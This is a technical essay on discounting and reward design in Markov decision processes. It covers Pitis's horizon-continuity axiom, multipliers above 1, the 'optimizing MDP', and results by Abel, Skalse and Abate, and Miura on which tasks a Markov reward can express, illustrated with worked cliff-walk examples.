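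The effect of changing the discount can also depend on how risk-averse the agent is. Moghimi and colleagues consider a grid with six possible destinations that differ in distance and in how uncertain their payoffs are. They compare a constant discount of 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting at three levels of risk aversion, and find that each of the six combinations has a different best destination. Switching to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer destination, because hyperbolic weights fall faster at first. It makes both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one, because the safer payoffs are further away and hyperbolic weights fall more slowly later on.

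## How do the axioms handle an endless future?

Applying the formula from Theorem 3 n times expresses a policy's utility as the discounted rewards from its first n steps plus the discounted utility of everything after them. The rewards alone add up to the utility only if that last term shrinks to zero as n grows. The first six axioms don't restrict this term, because they compare futures only one step at a time. Pitis therefore adds a seventh axiom, horizon continuity.

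### Horizon continuity

Let ΠₙΩ be the policy that follows Π for n steps and Ω from then on. The axiom requires, for every state s and all policies Π and Ω:

U(s, ΠₙΩ) approaches U(s, Π) as n grows.

Following a good plan for long enough before switching to a bad one must therefore be almost as good as never switching. Pitis describes this as a mild form of impatience.

An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward violates the axiom. In the machine example, servicing forever earns an average of 6 per step. Running forever earns an average of 0, because the machine eventually breaks. Servicing for n steps and then running forever also averages 0 for every n, so the average does not approach 6 as n grows.

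This owner still satisfies the first six axioms. A single step doesn't change a long-run average, so the utility before any action equals the expected utility after it. Every reward in the formula is then 0 and every multiplier is 1, which leaves all of the utility in the term that was supposed to shrink.

Horizon continuity requires that what the agent does in the very distant future make almost no difference. This also rules out the preferences of an owner who cares only about whether the machine ever breaks. If the owner services it for n steps and then runs it forever, it is certain to break, however large n is. A designer who wants an agent never to cause a disaster may have a similar goal.

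Without the axiom, Pitis's proof that some stationary policy is optimal would fail. Suppose an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or press a button, which earns 1 at every step from then on. If only the average matters, "wait once, then press" is a best policy. But an agent that applies this policy's first-step rule, which is to wait, at every step never presses the button.

### Multipliers above 1

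Horizon continuity limits how multipliers accumulate, but it does not cap any single one. Pitis shows this with a variant of the cliff walk. Staying on the high path still has a reward of 25, but its multiplier is now 1.2, and half the time the walker trips and slides down to the middle path. Suppose the walker keeps trying to stay high and, after a slip, walks down to the low path at once, which is worth 80. The utility U of this plan satisfies

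U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6U, so U = 182.5.

A walker who never tripped would collect 25 + 30 + 36 + …, a total that grows without limit. But the chance of still being on the high path halves with each step. After ten steps, a reward there has a weight of about 6.2 and a probability of 1 in 1,024, so its expected weight is about 0.006. If the multiplier were 2 or more, the slips would no longer offset the growing weights, and the plan would have no finite utility.

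Without the slips, even a multiplier of 1.2 would violate horizon continuity. Staying high forever would have a utility of −125 according to the equation x = 25 + 1.2x, but waiting n steps before walking down would have a utility of −125 + 195 × 1.2ⁿ, which moves further from −125 as n grows.

Some multipliers above 1, like the train's 1.8, only reflect the choice of scale. Rescaling can't remove the 1.2 here, because a walker who doesn't slip returns to the same path.

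### Do impossible histories need a utility?

Two earlier theories, by Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983), lead to nearly the same formula but require the multiplier to be at most 1. As Pitis presents their argument, they compare trajectories and assume that every sequence of steps has a utility, that these utilities are bounded, and that at least one of them is not zero. Suppose some step has a multiplier of 1.2. Its reward must be 0, because otherwise repeating the step forever would give rewards with no finite sum. Putting this step repeatedly in front of a trajectory with utility 10 raises the utility to 12, then 14.4, and after fifty repetitions to about 91,000. With enough repetitions the utility exceeds any bound, so no multiplier can be above 1.

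Pitis replies that the argument relies on trajectories that may be impossible. A chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which the same pawn makes the same opening move forever. If the process rules out repeating a step, we can't use endless repetition of that step to limit its multiplier.

This reply doesn't cover the slipping walker, who has a small but positive chance of staying high for any given number of steps. A walker who lasts fifty steps has collected a discounted total of more than a million. To defend this example, Pitis has to argue instead that his axioms give utilities to prospects, and that a prospect's utility can be finite even if the totals along its possible trajectories have no upper limit.

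A multiplier above 1 can occur even when totals are bounded, but it is less significant there because rescaling the utilities can remove it. Suppose a farmer alternates between sowing, with a multiplier of 1.2, and harvesting, with a multiplier of 0.7. Each full cycle multiplies later utilities by 0.84, so the total stays bounded. If we multiply all utilities at harvest time by about 1.31, both multipliers become about 0.92. In any process with finitely many states, some rescaling brings every multiplier below 1 if the multipliers around each repeatable loop have a product below 1, although the new multipliers may depend on the next state. The strongest case for multipliers above 1 therefore requires accepting possible histories with unlimited totals.

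### When does a best policy exist?

If there are finitely many states, we can use a matrix to check whether the discounted future shrinks. For a stationary policy, let each entry of the matrix M be the probability of moving from one state to another, times the multiplier for that step. The entries of Mⁿ give the expected weight of each state after n steps. Pitis proves in Theorem 4 that Mⁿ shrinks to zero if horizon continuity holds. This happens exactly when the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

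For the slipping walker, the weights starting from the high path add up to 1.2 after one step, 1.26 after two, 0.69 after ten and 0.01 after fifty. The total rises at first but eventually shrinks toward zero because the spectral radius is 0.9, which is less than 1.

The theorem needs a small correction. Pitis writes each policy's utilities as a vector with one entry per state and assumes that these vectors span the space. He infers that the differences between them also span it, which does not follow. In the original cliff example, every policy is worth 100 on the low path, so all the differences are 0 there. A reward of −20 and a multiplier of 1.2 for staying low would reproduce the 100 and leave all preferences unchanged, but the weights on the low path would grow forever. The theorem holds if we assume instead that the differences span the space. In the cliff example, we can also set the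 multiplier below 1, since the low path offers no choice.

Even if every policy has a finite utility, the usual methods aren't guaranteed to find a best one, and Pitis left a rigorous analysis of convergence for later. Economists had to solve a similar problem because some of their models use discount factors that vary and sometimes exceed 1, for instance when real interest rates are negative. In *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, Stachurski and Zhang (2019) let the discount factor depend on outside conditions that change at random. They require "eventual discounting", meaning that for some n, the expected product of the first n discount factors is below 1 whatever the initial conditions. They prove that if rewards are bounded and some continuity conditions hold, a best policy exists and the standard methods of computing it converge.

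Eventual discounting is equivalent to a spectral radius below 1. In one example, the discount factor is 1.02 and has at most an 82 per cent chance of staying there each period, before it drops below 1 for good. The condition holds because 0.82 × 1.02 is about 0.84, which is below 1. It also holds on the high path, where 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) reports a spectral radius of 0.9996 for a model whose factors range from 0.95 to 1.04.

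An average factor below 1 does not guarantee eventual discounting, because high factors may come in long runs. Suppose the factor is 1.1 half the time and 0.8 the other half, averaging 0.95. Eventual discounting holds if each period's factor is independent of the last, but fails if the factor has at least a 6/7 chance of staying the same from one period to the next.

In Stachurski and Zhang's model, the agent cannot influence the discount factor, whereas Pitis's multiplier depends on the action. If the walker could hold on to a rail and never slip, with the same multiplier of 1.2, that policy would have no finite utility, so the condition must hold for every policy. A more general theorem in *Dynamic Programming* covers multipliers that depend on the action. Applied to Pitis's formula with finitely many states and actions, it shows that if the spectral radius is below 1 for every stationary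 policy, one of these policies is best from every state. Policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy using its current values, finds such a policy in finitely many rounds.

The condition would be hard to weaken much. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) applies a similar test to a person who lives off savings, and proves that the best achievable value is infinite if the spectral radius exceeds 1. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.98, their savings grow by 5 per cent a year, and their utility is the square root of what they spend. Each year of waiting multiplies the discounted utility of spending everything by 0.98 × √1.05, or about 1.004. Waiting another year is always better, so no plan is best even though the discount factor is below 1. This can happen because the rewards have no upper limit.

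### Caring only about the long run

Maximising average reward violates horizon continuity, but it isn't obviously irrational. Someone who designs a cooling system to run for decades may see no reason to count this hour more than any other. Bowling and colleagues' rule allows such goals, since it only requires a policy to be better at every sufficiently long horizon.

In the machine example without discounting, running is ahead of servicing for the first eleven steps, when its expected total is 68.6 and servicing's is 66. Servicing is ahead from the twelfth step on, so it is the better policy. Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher average reward always wins under this rule, which can also rank policies with equal averages. If two policies are identical except that one earns a single bonus of 4, their averages are the same, but the one with the bonus stays ahead by 4 at every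 horizon.

However, the rule can't rank every pair of policies. Suppose one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and another earns 0.5 once and then nothing. The first policy's total alternates between 1 and 0 while the second's stays at 0.5, so neither policy stays ahead. A person can therefore have complete preferences over finite histories but incomplete preferences over endless policies.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that average reward is a better objective than discounted reward for tasks that never end. Their argument concerns function approximation, in which a compact formula such as a neural network replaces a table that has an entry for every state. With a table, some policy has the highest discounted value from every state. A compact formula usually can't represent every policy, and it may leave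 out the best one. The policies it can represent may then each be better from some states and worse from others.

For example, if an agent has to follow the same driving rule in Britain and France, discounted values don't identify a best rule.

One reply is to average each policy's value over the possible starting states, which gives a single number to maximise. Naik and colleagues reject this because it puts too much weight on the early part of the agent's life, and the agent may never return to its starting states. This is an objection to discounting the future, but it doesn't show that discounted values fail to provide an objective. In Pitis's framework, a policy with a distribution over starting states is a lottery over prospects, and the axioms rank all such lotteries.

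Naik and colleagues also consider weighting each state by the share of time that the policy spends there. The weighted average of the discounted values, multiplied by 1 − γ, then equals the average reward for every γ. Suppose a policy alternates between rewards of 0 and 2. At γ = 0.5, the two states have values of 4/3 and 8/3, which average 2, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 1. At γ = 0.9, the values average 10, and multiplying by 1 − γ again gives 1. With these weights, the choice of γ does not affect which policy is best.

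In a finite MDP, the same policy is optimal from every state for all discount factors above a critical value, and this "Blackwell-optimal" policy also maximises average reward. For the machine, the critical value is about 0.87. Naik and colleagues object that the critical value depends on how the environment works, which a learning agent doesn't know beforehand. They also object that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1.

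### Treating all times equally

Average reward is appealing partly because it favours no moment over any other. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), the economist Peter Diamond found that no continuous ranking of endless utility streams can both treat all periods equally and count more utility in any period as better.

The same conflict arises with horizon continuity. Suppose an agent can take a prize once, at any step. If all times count equally, waiting n steps before taking the prize has the same utility for every n. By horizon continuity, these utilities must approach the utility of waiting forever, which brings nothing. The prize is therefore worth no more than nothing.

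The criteria discussed above resolve the conflict in different ways.

| Criterion | Are all times equal? | Does one extra reward matter? | Does horizon continuity hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum with γ below 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average reward | Yes | No | No |
| Bowling and colleagues' rule with γ = 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

The conflict arises only if the agent can postpone the prize forever. If a task must end within a hundred steps, a discount factor of 1 treats every step equally and still satisfies horizon continuity, because switching policies after the last step changes nothing.

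## Is it enough that a constant discount can match the best policy?

The cliff example shows that no constant discount factor ranks every plan correctly, but a constant factor can still get the best plan right. Pitis proves that if preferences satisfy his axioms and some stationary policy is best from every state, then for any γ below 1 there are rewards that make the same policy best and give every state its true optimal utility. That is enough for an agent that always finds the best policy. Most agents don't always find it, so it also matters how these rewards rank the other policies.

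### The optimizing MDP

Let U*(s) be the utility of following the best policy from state s, and let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a first and following the best policy afterwards. The best policy always takes an action with the highest U*(s, a), so U*(s) is the largest of these numbers. For any γ below 1, Pitis sets

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Moving the last term to the other side gives U*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)], and therefore

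U*(s) = the maximum over a of R(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)].

This is the Bellman optimality equation, which the optimal values of an MDP with these rewards must satisfy. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, it has only one bounded solution, so the optimal values V* equal the optimal utilities U*. The optimal action values match too, so the same actions are best. This is Theorem 6 of Pitis, who calls the resulting MDP the "optimizing MDP". It is unique for each γ, because any reward with the same optimal state-action values must satisfy the same equation.

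The formula uses only the utility of each first action when the best behaviour follows, and a constant γ can reproduce any such list of utilities. The true multipliers Γ(s, a) do not appear in the formula. On the cliff, these optimal utilities are 100 on the low path, 80 in the middle and 70 at the top.

| Action | U*(s, a) | U* of the next path | R at γ = 0.9 | R at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
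| Stay low | 100 | 100 | 100 − 90 = 10 | 100 |
| Step down from the middle | 80 | 100 | 80 − 90 = −10 | 80 |
| Stay in the middle | 70 | 80 | 70 − 72 = −2 | 70 |
| Step down from the top | 70 | 80 | 70 − 72 = −2 | 70 |
| Stay high | 60 | 70 | 60 − 63 = −3 | 60 |

The last column shows how the theorem works. With γ = 0 the agent looks only at its next reward, but it still acts optimally because the rewards are the optimal utilities themselves, which means the designer has already done all the planning. At γ = 0.9 the agent does some of the planning, but the designer still has to know the optimal utilities to write down the rewards.

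Matching only the best policy is easier still. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this problem "rather trivial" for a stationary policy that doesn't randomise. Their reward is 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action.

The best policy is also fairly insensitive to γ. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for fixed rewards and finitely many states and actions, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 split into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies doesn't change within an interval. If we keep the rewards from the γ = 0.9 column and change only γ, walking down to the low path remains best for every γ above 0.4. Below 0.4, it is best to go to the middle path and stay there.

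### When the low path is out of reach

Suppose a rockfall closes the descent from the middle path to the low one. A walker at the top should stay there, because staying is worth 50 and going down to remain in the middle is worth −2. But an agent with the optimizing rewards for γ = 0.9 earns −3 per step by staying high (a value of −30) and −2 per step by going down and staying in the middle (a value of −20). It therefore goes down and loses 52 in true utility. Another γ, with its own optimizing rewards, would not help, because the gap of 10 between these values is the same for every γ.

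The rewards fail because the designer computed them from the old transitions. The rewards of −3 and −2 come from optimal utilities of 70 and 80. The upper paths have those utilities only because they lead to the low path. If we recompute the rewards after the rockfall, staying high earns 5, staying in the middle earns 0, and stepping down from the top earns −2, so the agent stays where it is.

The simple reward from Skalse and Abate fails in the same way. It gives −1 per step for staying on either upper path and 0 for stepping down, so at γ = 0.9 going down and staying in the middle is worth −9, while staying high is worth −10. Specifying only the best policy leaves open what the agent should do when that policy is unavailable.

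Pitis's axioms cover preferences within a single process, and the rockfall changes the process. To say that staying high is still worth 50, we therefore have to assume that the closure doesn't change what the other plans are worth. We don't need this assumption if the descent stays open but the agent never discovers it. An agent that learns by trial and error and never steps down from the middle will learn the values −30 and −20 and settle on the middle path. This is 52 worse than staying at the top by the original preferences.

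Moving to the middle does have the advantage of putting the low path only a step away. Suppose the agent explores by trying the descent with probability q at each step in the middle. With Pitis's rewards and multipliers, going down from the top is then truly better than staying high only if q is above about one in four.

### From regret in the model to true loss

Pitis's Theorem 7 gives the exact relation between how badly a policy does in the optimizing MDP and how badly it does in truth. It assumes finitely many states. The regret of a policy is the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value, V* − V, and the true loss is the corresponding gap in utility, U* − U. If we write both as vectors with one entry per state,

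true loss = (I − ΓT)⁻¹ (I − γT) × regret.

Here, I is the identity matrix, T contains the policy's transition probabilities, and Γ is a diagonal matrix of the true multipliers for the actions the policy takes.

The formula can be read as two operations. Multiplying the regret by I − γT undoes the constant discounting and recovers the loss from each step, which is the amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best one when optimal behaviour follows. Multiplying by (I − ΓT)⁻¹ then adds these losses up again with the correct multipliers. The optimizing MDP gives the correct loss for each step, so its errors come only from how it adds the losses up.

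In this example, the policy is to always stay on the current path, and γ = 0.9. Every state leads back to itself, so T is the identity matrix and each path can be treated separately.

| Start | Regret in the model | Loss per step | True multiplier | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 70 − (−30) = 100 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 0.5 | 10/0.5 = 20 |
| Middle | 80 − (−20) = 100 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 0.875 | 10/0.125 = 80 |

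The same regret of 100 corresponds to a true loss of 20 in one place and 80 in the other. Even from the same starting point, a policy with less regret can have a greater true loss. Going from the top to the middle and staying there has a regret of 90 and a true loss of 72, while staying high has a regret of 100 and a true loss of 20. Pitis stresses that his theorem does not remove these reversals.

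The discrepancy grows with the number of mistakes, as we can see by letting the walker wait for a while before walking down.

| Steps of waiting | Top, true utility | Top, value in the model | Middle, true utility | Middle, value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 51 | 61.3 | 61 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 29.0 | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Forever | 50 | −30 | 0 | −20 |

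Pitis suggests that an agent that does better in its approximate model will tend to actually be better off, and the theorem supports a version of this. If a policy's regret is at most ε from every state, its loss at any single step is also at most ε. If the largest true multiplier is g < 1, these losses add up to at most ε/(1 − g). In the cliff example, g is 0.9, so a policy with a regret of at most 1 on every path has a true loss of at most 10. The guarantee requires low regret from all states, including ones the agent rarely visits, and it gives little information about policies that are far from optimal.

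Setting γ at least as high as every true multiplier also ensures that the model never overstates the utility of a policy. This holds on the cliff at γ = 0.9, where every value in the table is at or below the true utility. But at γ = 0.5, the optimizing MDP assigns 60 to staying in the middle forever, a policy whose true utility is 0. Pitis notes that overstatement cannot be ruled out in general, because his axioms allow multipliers above 1.

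### Tasks that go beyond a best policy

Abel and colleagues also find that matching the best policy is not enough. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward to convey it to an agent, Bob. Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. They compare deterministic policies by their value from a fixed starting state.

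Under a strict reading of a set of acceptable policies, every acceptable policy must be optimal, while under a lenient reading, each only has to have a higher value than every unacceptable policy. Suppose an agent has two actions in each of two states, left and right, and alternates between the states whatever it does. Alice accepts every policy except "always take action 2". No reward satisfies the strict reading, but with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 satisfies the lenient one. The three acceptable policies then have values of 10, about 5.3 and about 4.7, and the unacceptable one has a value of 0.

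A policy's value in this environment is the sum of what it earns on the left and on the right. The values of the two policies that mix the actions therefore add up to the same total as the values of the two that don't. If three of the four policies have the highest value, the fourth must too.

The same sum explains why no reward can express the task of taking a different action in each state. If both policies that do this have the highest value, the two policies that take the same action in every state must have it too. Bowling and colleagues call this the "entailment" case. Their "steady state" case is the other counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches.

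### A test for whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to find a suitable reward or show that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each state-action pair's weight is the expected discounted number of times the agent visits it. The environment, the policy and γ fix these weights, so requiring one policy to be better than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest margin. If no positive margin is possible, no Markov reward expresses the task.

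For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm checks only their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, rather than every unacceptable policy. This is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. Such a path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through a neighbour, so if all the neighbours are worse than the acceptable policies, all other unacceptable policies are worse too.

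The test runs in time polynomial in the size of the task, but a task can be very large. Ten states and four actions give more than a million deterministic policies to order. The polynomial running time also requires that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard if Alice can use only finitely many different rewards, such as 0 and 1. No efficient algorithm is known for NP-hard problems.

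The method extends to several environments at once, because Alice can combine their inequalities. But a task may be expressible in each of two environments and still have no single reward that works in both. Abel and colleagues prove this with an example in which Bob should take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. In the first environment, action 1 keeps him in place and action 2 moves him to the other state. In the second, these effects are swapped. A reward that depends only on the state must favour one of the two states, but each environment requires a different one.

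They conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will inhabit, but they acknowledge that their example supports this only when the reward depends only on the state. If the reward can also depend on the action, Alice can reward action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other, which works in both environments. The optimizing MDP on the cliff also has rewards that depend on actions, but it fails after the rockfall because the best policy changes.

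### How often do rewards fail?

To see whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues ran their test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. By default, each environment had four states, three actions, randomly drawn transitions and γ = 0.95, and each task had two acceptable policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, γ, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed. They drew 200 tasks for each setting.

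In nearly all settings, some of the tasks were inexpressible. More tasks were expressible under the lenient reading than under the strict one. Fewer were expressible when there were more acceptable policies or when these policies differed more from each other. Abel and colleagues highlight the effect of differences between policies, rather than any effect of γ, and caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

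A result from Skalse and Abate explains why γ matters so little under the strict reading. They prove that a set of policies can be exactly the set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains every policy that takes only permitted actions, including policies that choose among them at random. This condition does not depend on the discount factor.

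We can use the condition to count which pairs of policies can be the only optimal ones. Suppose there are four states and three actions, and every state is reachable under every policy. There are then 81 deterministic policies. Two of them can be the only optimal ones if they differ in exactly one state. If they differ in more than one, swapping the action in just one of those states gives a third optimal policy. Each policy differs in exactly one state from 8 of the 80 others, so one in ten random pairs is expressible at any γ above 0.

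The condition also excludes any task whose only best policy is random. No Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because always playing rock would then be just as good.

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues used their algorithm to design a reward for the small grid with a goal and a fire. The agent's moves went sideways 35 per cent of the time, and the two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. The researchers compared this reward with the usual one of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, using a standard learning algorithm over 50 runs of 250 episodes. The agent quickly learned one of the acceptable policies with the designed reward, but learned slightly different behaviour with the usual one. This shows that a designed reward can convey a task to a learner, although Abel and colleagues point out that neither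 behaviour is better in itself.

The results on random tasks are weak evidence about how often a person's goals would be inexpressible. The experiment measures how restrictive Markov rewards are across all conceivable tasks, and no rational person would have most of those tasks as goals. Nobody has a reason, for example, to accept two policies chosen at random and reject the other 79.

### Which orders can a Markov reward express?

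Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as an order of all policies, including randomised ones, and they study natural kinds of order instead of random ones. Suppose a designer has several rewards with a common γ and a rule that combines them into an order of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward with the same γ can express this order only if a weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same order.

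This excludes, for example, ranking policies by their worst result on any of the rewards. Suppose a robot serves two households, and one policy brings them 10 and 0 while another brings them 0 and 10. Each policy's worst result is 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them brings each household 5 in expectation, so this ranking prefers the coin toss to either policy. Under a single reward, the coin toss would have the average value of the two policies, so it could not be better than both. Pitis's axioms also rule out this preference, because it violates independence. Like the cap on expected cost, this goal is therefore not evidence that a rational preference needs a variable discount.

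Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards have the same γ of at least 0.5 and put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one discounted total must be a positive affine transformation of the other. A designer therefore cannot make an agent averse to risk by finding a new reward whose total is, say, the logarithm of the old total.

They leave open whether the theorem needs its exact condition on γ. It needs some condition of this kind, because when γ is very low, the earliest difference between two trajectories decides which one ranks higher. Suppose γ is 0.2 and there are three kinds of step, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If we change the 2 to a 3, later rewards still can't outweigh an earlier difference, so the order of all trajectories stays the same, but the new totals are not an affine transformation of the old ones. At the discount factors designers normally use, 0.9 or higher,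 a change like this would alter the order.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, makes rewards more expressive by using several at once and accepting a policy if its value on each of them reaches a set minimum. Two rewards are enough for the task of taking different actions in two states. At γ = 0.9, suppose action 2 earns 1 of one reward and −1 of the other, and action 1 earns 0 of both. If the minimums are 2 and −8, the discounted number of times that the agent takes action 2 must lie between 2 and 8. When the agent alternates between the states, this number is 0 or 10 for the policies that take the same action in both states and about 4.7 or 5.3 for those that take different actions, so only the latter are accepted.

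Miura proves that multiple rewards, each with a minimum, can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the rest, provided that no acceptable policy has the same discounted visits as an unacceptable one. If we plot all policies by their discounted visits, the deterministic ones are corners of the resulting shape, so a flat cut can separate any one corner from the others. Each cut corresponds to one reward and its minimum. A task may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, although one cut often removes several.

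The method sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones but doesn't rank them further. It also accepts some odd mixtures. An agent that picks one of the two actions at random at every step is acceptable because its expected discounted count of action 2 is 5. An agent that tosses a coin once and then follows one of the two unacceptable policies is also acceptable. Miura observes that such tasks can violate independence.

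### Agents that fall short of the best policy

Considering only the best policy is most justified when an agent can compute that policy. In a small process with known transitions, standard methods find an optimal policy exactly, so the ranking of the other policies never affects what the agent does. A designer can then use a constant discount factor without losing anything, but must first find the optimal utilities.

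Pitis doubts that this describes general-purpose agents. Humans are the only ones he knows of, and their rationality is limited. He thinks human preferences may be so complex that no intelligent being, natural or artificial, will ever find the policy that best satisfies them. Skalse and Abate make the same point about robots, for which finding a globally optimal policy is usually infeasible. Since a learning algorithm will produce a suboptimal policy, they argue that only a reward that orders policies correctly can robustly ensure that the policy is a good one.

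This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that every reversal in the order does harm. An agent with little regret everywhere actually loses little, and an agent that makes a single mistake loses exactly what the optimizing MDP predicts. The danger is that an agent repeats the same kind of mistake for a long time because it hasn't discovered something better or can't do it. Such failures are common enough that a designer should plan for them.

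In some cases the designer can do so and keep the constant discount. On the cliff, the earlier MDP with rewards of 5 and 0 for staying on the top and middle paths has the same best policy, and its agent stays high if the descent to the low path is closed or unknown. However, this MDP understates how bad a short delay at the top is. With a constant discount, the designer has to decide which of these errors matters less.

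## Can a larger state or a changed model restore a constant discount?

With a constant discount on the cliff's three states, the designer must choose between errors. The designer can avoid that choice by letting the discount vary, letting rewards depend on the past, adding information to the state, or altering the transitions. Each change can reproduce the walker's preferences exactly, but each has a drawback.

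### Letting the discount vary

The most direct repair is to accept Theorem 3 and specify two functions, R(s, a) and Γ(s, a), instead of a reward function and a constant discount. Pitis calls the result an MDP-Γ. He says his axioms justify a slight generalisation of a formalism that the computer scientist Martha White proposed in 2017 for practical reasons. In White's formalism, each transition has its own discount, which must lie between 0 and 1, and a discount of 0 marks the end of a task.

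The usual algorithms need little change. They multiply the value of the next state by Γ(s, a) instead of γ before adding it to the reward. According to Pitis, White's analysis shows that standard algorithms converge if no discount exceeds 1.

However, the designer now has to get a second function right, and utilities can be very sensitive to it. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100 at a multiplier of 0.990 and about 111 at 0.991. Multipliers also depend on the length of a step, so 0.9 per minute is equivalent to about 0.002 per hour. A designer using a constant γ faces the same problems but has only one number to set.

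Pitis also suggests dividing the task among several MDPs. The agent picks a goal, then uses an MDP built for that goal, with its own rewards and possibly its own γ. On the cliff, the goals could be "reach the low path", "stay high" and "stay in the middle". The designer ranks these goals directly, so if a rockfall closes the descent to the low path, the agent moves on to the next goal, "stay high". Pitis expects people to find it easier to rank goals accurately than to rank detailed plans. But the discount is then constant only within each goal, and the ranking of the goals does not come from a discounted sum.

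### Rewards that depend on history

A designer who wants to keep a constant γ can drop the Markov condition on rewards instead. Let u be an expected utility function over finite histories, and let hₜ be the history after t steps. The reward for step t is

rₜ = γ^(−(t−1)) × [u(hₜ) − u(hₜ₋₁)].

The discounted sum multiplies this reward by γ^(t−1), which cancels the first factor. The remaining differences add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. This construction works for every preference over finite histories that satisfies the four expected-utility axioms, including those that violate memorylessness. With γ = 1, it is Bowling and colleagues' construction from the discussion of those axioms.

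The discount is formally constant, but the reward cancels it at every step. Any positive γ up to 1 gives the same ranking, so γ no longer represents anything about time.

The rewards can also grow without bound, while the usual convergence guarantees require bounded rewards. The robot's history is worth 10 if it has delivered exactly one cup of coffee and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, a second delivery gets a reward of about −11 at step 2, −1,750 at step 50 and −339,000 at step 100. The rewards stay bounded if the changes in utility shrink at least as fast as the discount. On the high path, for example, changes of 25, 12.5 and 6.25 give rewards of 25, 13.9 and 7.7.

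A larger state can also require more memory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that with only the expected-utility axioms, the best decision may depend on the agent's entire past. With four states and three actions, there are up to twelve possible state-action pairs at each step, and so about 62 billion possible ten-step histories.

They also identify goals that need no memory. In chess or freestyle swimming, only the final result matters, while in gymnastics and figure skating, how the athlete performs matters too. They call preferences of the first kind "path-oblivious". If every state can be reached from some starting state, these preferences have a utility of the form φ(s′) − φ(s), where s is the first state, s′ is the last, and φ is a function of the state called a potential. With γ = 1, the reward for a step is the change in potential, which is Markov. With γ below 1, undoing the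 discount still requires a count of the steps.

### One extra number

The walker's earlier actions affect later rewards only through the product of the multipliers so far, so we can add a single number y to the state instead of the full history. This number starts at 1, and each action multiplies it by Γ(s, a)/γ. The reward in the new MDP is y × R(s, a), which is Markov because y is part of the state.

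The table shows the calculation for a walker at the top who waits one step and then walks down, with γ = 0.9.

| Action | R | y | Reward y × R | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay high | 25 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Step down from the top | −2 | 0.556 | −1.11 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Step down from the middle | −10 | 0.556 | −5.56 | 0.81 | −4.5 |
| Stay low forever | 10 per step | 0.556 | 5.56 per step | 0.729 at first | 40.5 |

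The contributions add up to 25 − 1 − 4.5 + 40.5 = 60, the plan's true utility. The value of y falls to 0.5/0.9 after the wait and then stays there, because every later multiplier equals γ.

The method works in general because each γ in the discount cancels a γ in y, leaving the product of the true multipliers. The value of a policy Π in the enlarged MDP is

V((s, y), Π) = y × U(s, Π).

For prospects that start with y = 1, this equals the true utility, so the MDP correctly ranks all of them and all lotteries over them. The value of y multiplies the utilities of all policies from the same state by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect their order. The best action therefore never depends on y, although the agent needs y to calculate discounted values.

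However, a learning agent may have trouble with very small values of y. Walking down from the top is always 20 better than staying there forever, but after ten steps of waiting, y has fallen to 0.003 and the difference in the enlarged MDP is only 0.06. An agent that estimates values with some error may treat the two plans as equally good. Dividing all values by y would fix this, but the agent would be calculating with the variable discount again.

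If the multipliers are above γ, y grows instead. At γ = 0.5, each step on the low path multiplies y by 1.8, so the rewards grow without limit. Setting γ at least as high as every multiplier prevents this, but the walker who slips has a multiplier of 1.2, and γ must be below 1. At γ = 0.9, y reaches about 17.8 after ten steps on the high path and keeps growing, so the rewards have no upper bound, although the expected total is still finite.

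### A chance of ending

If no multiplier Γ(s, a) exceeds γ, the designer can keep the original states and rewards and change the transitions instead. After each action, the process ends with probability 1 − Γ(s, a)/γ and earns nothing more. Later rewards are then weighted by γ × Γ(s, a)/γ = Γ(s, a).

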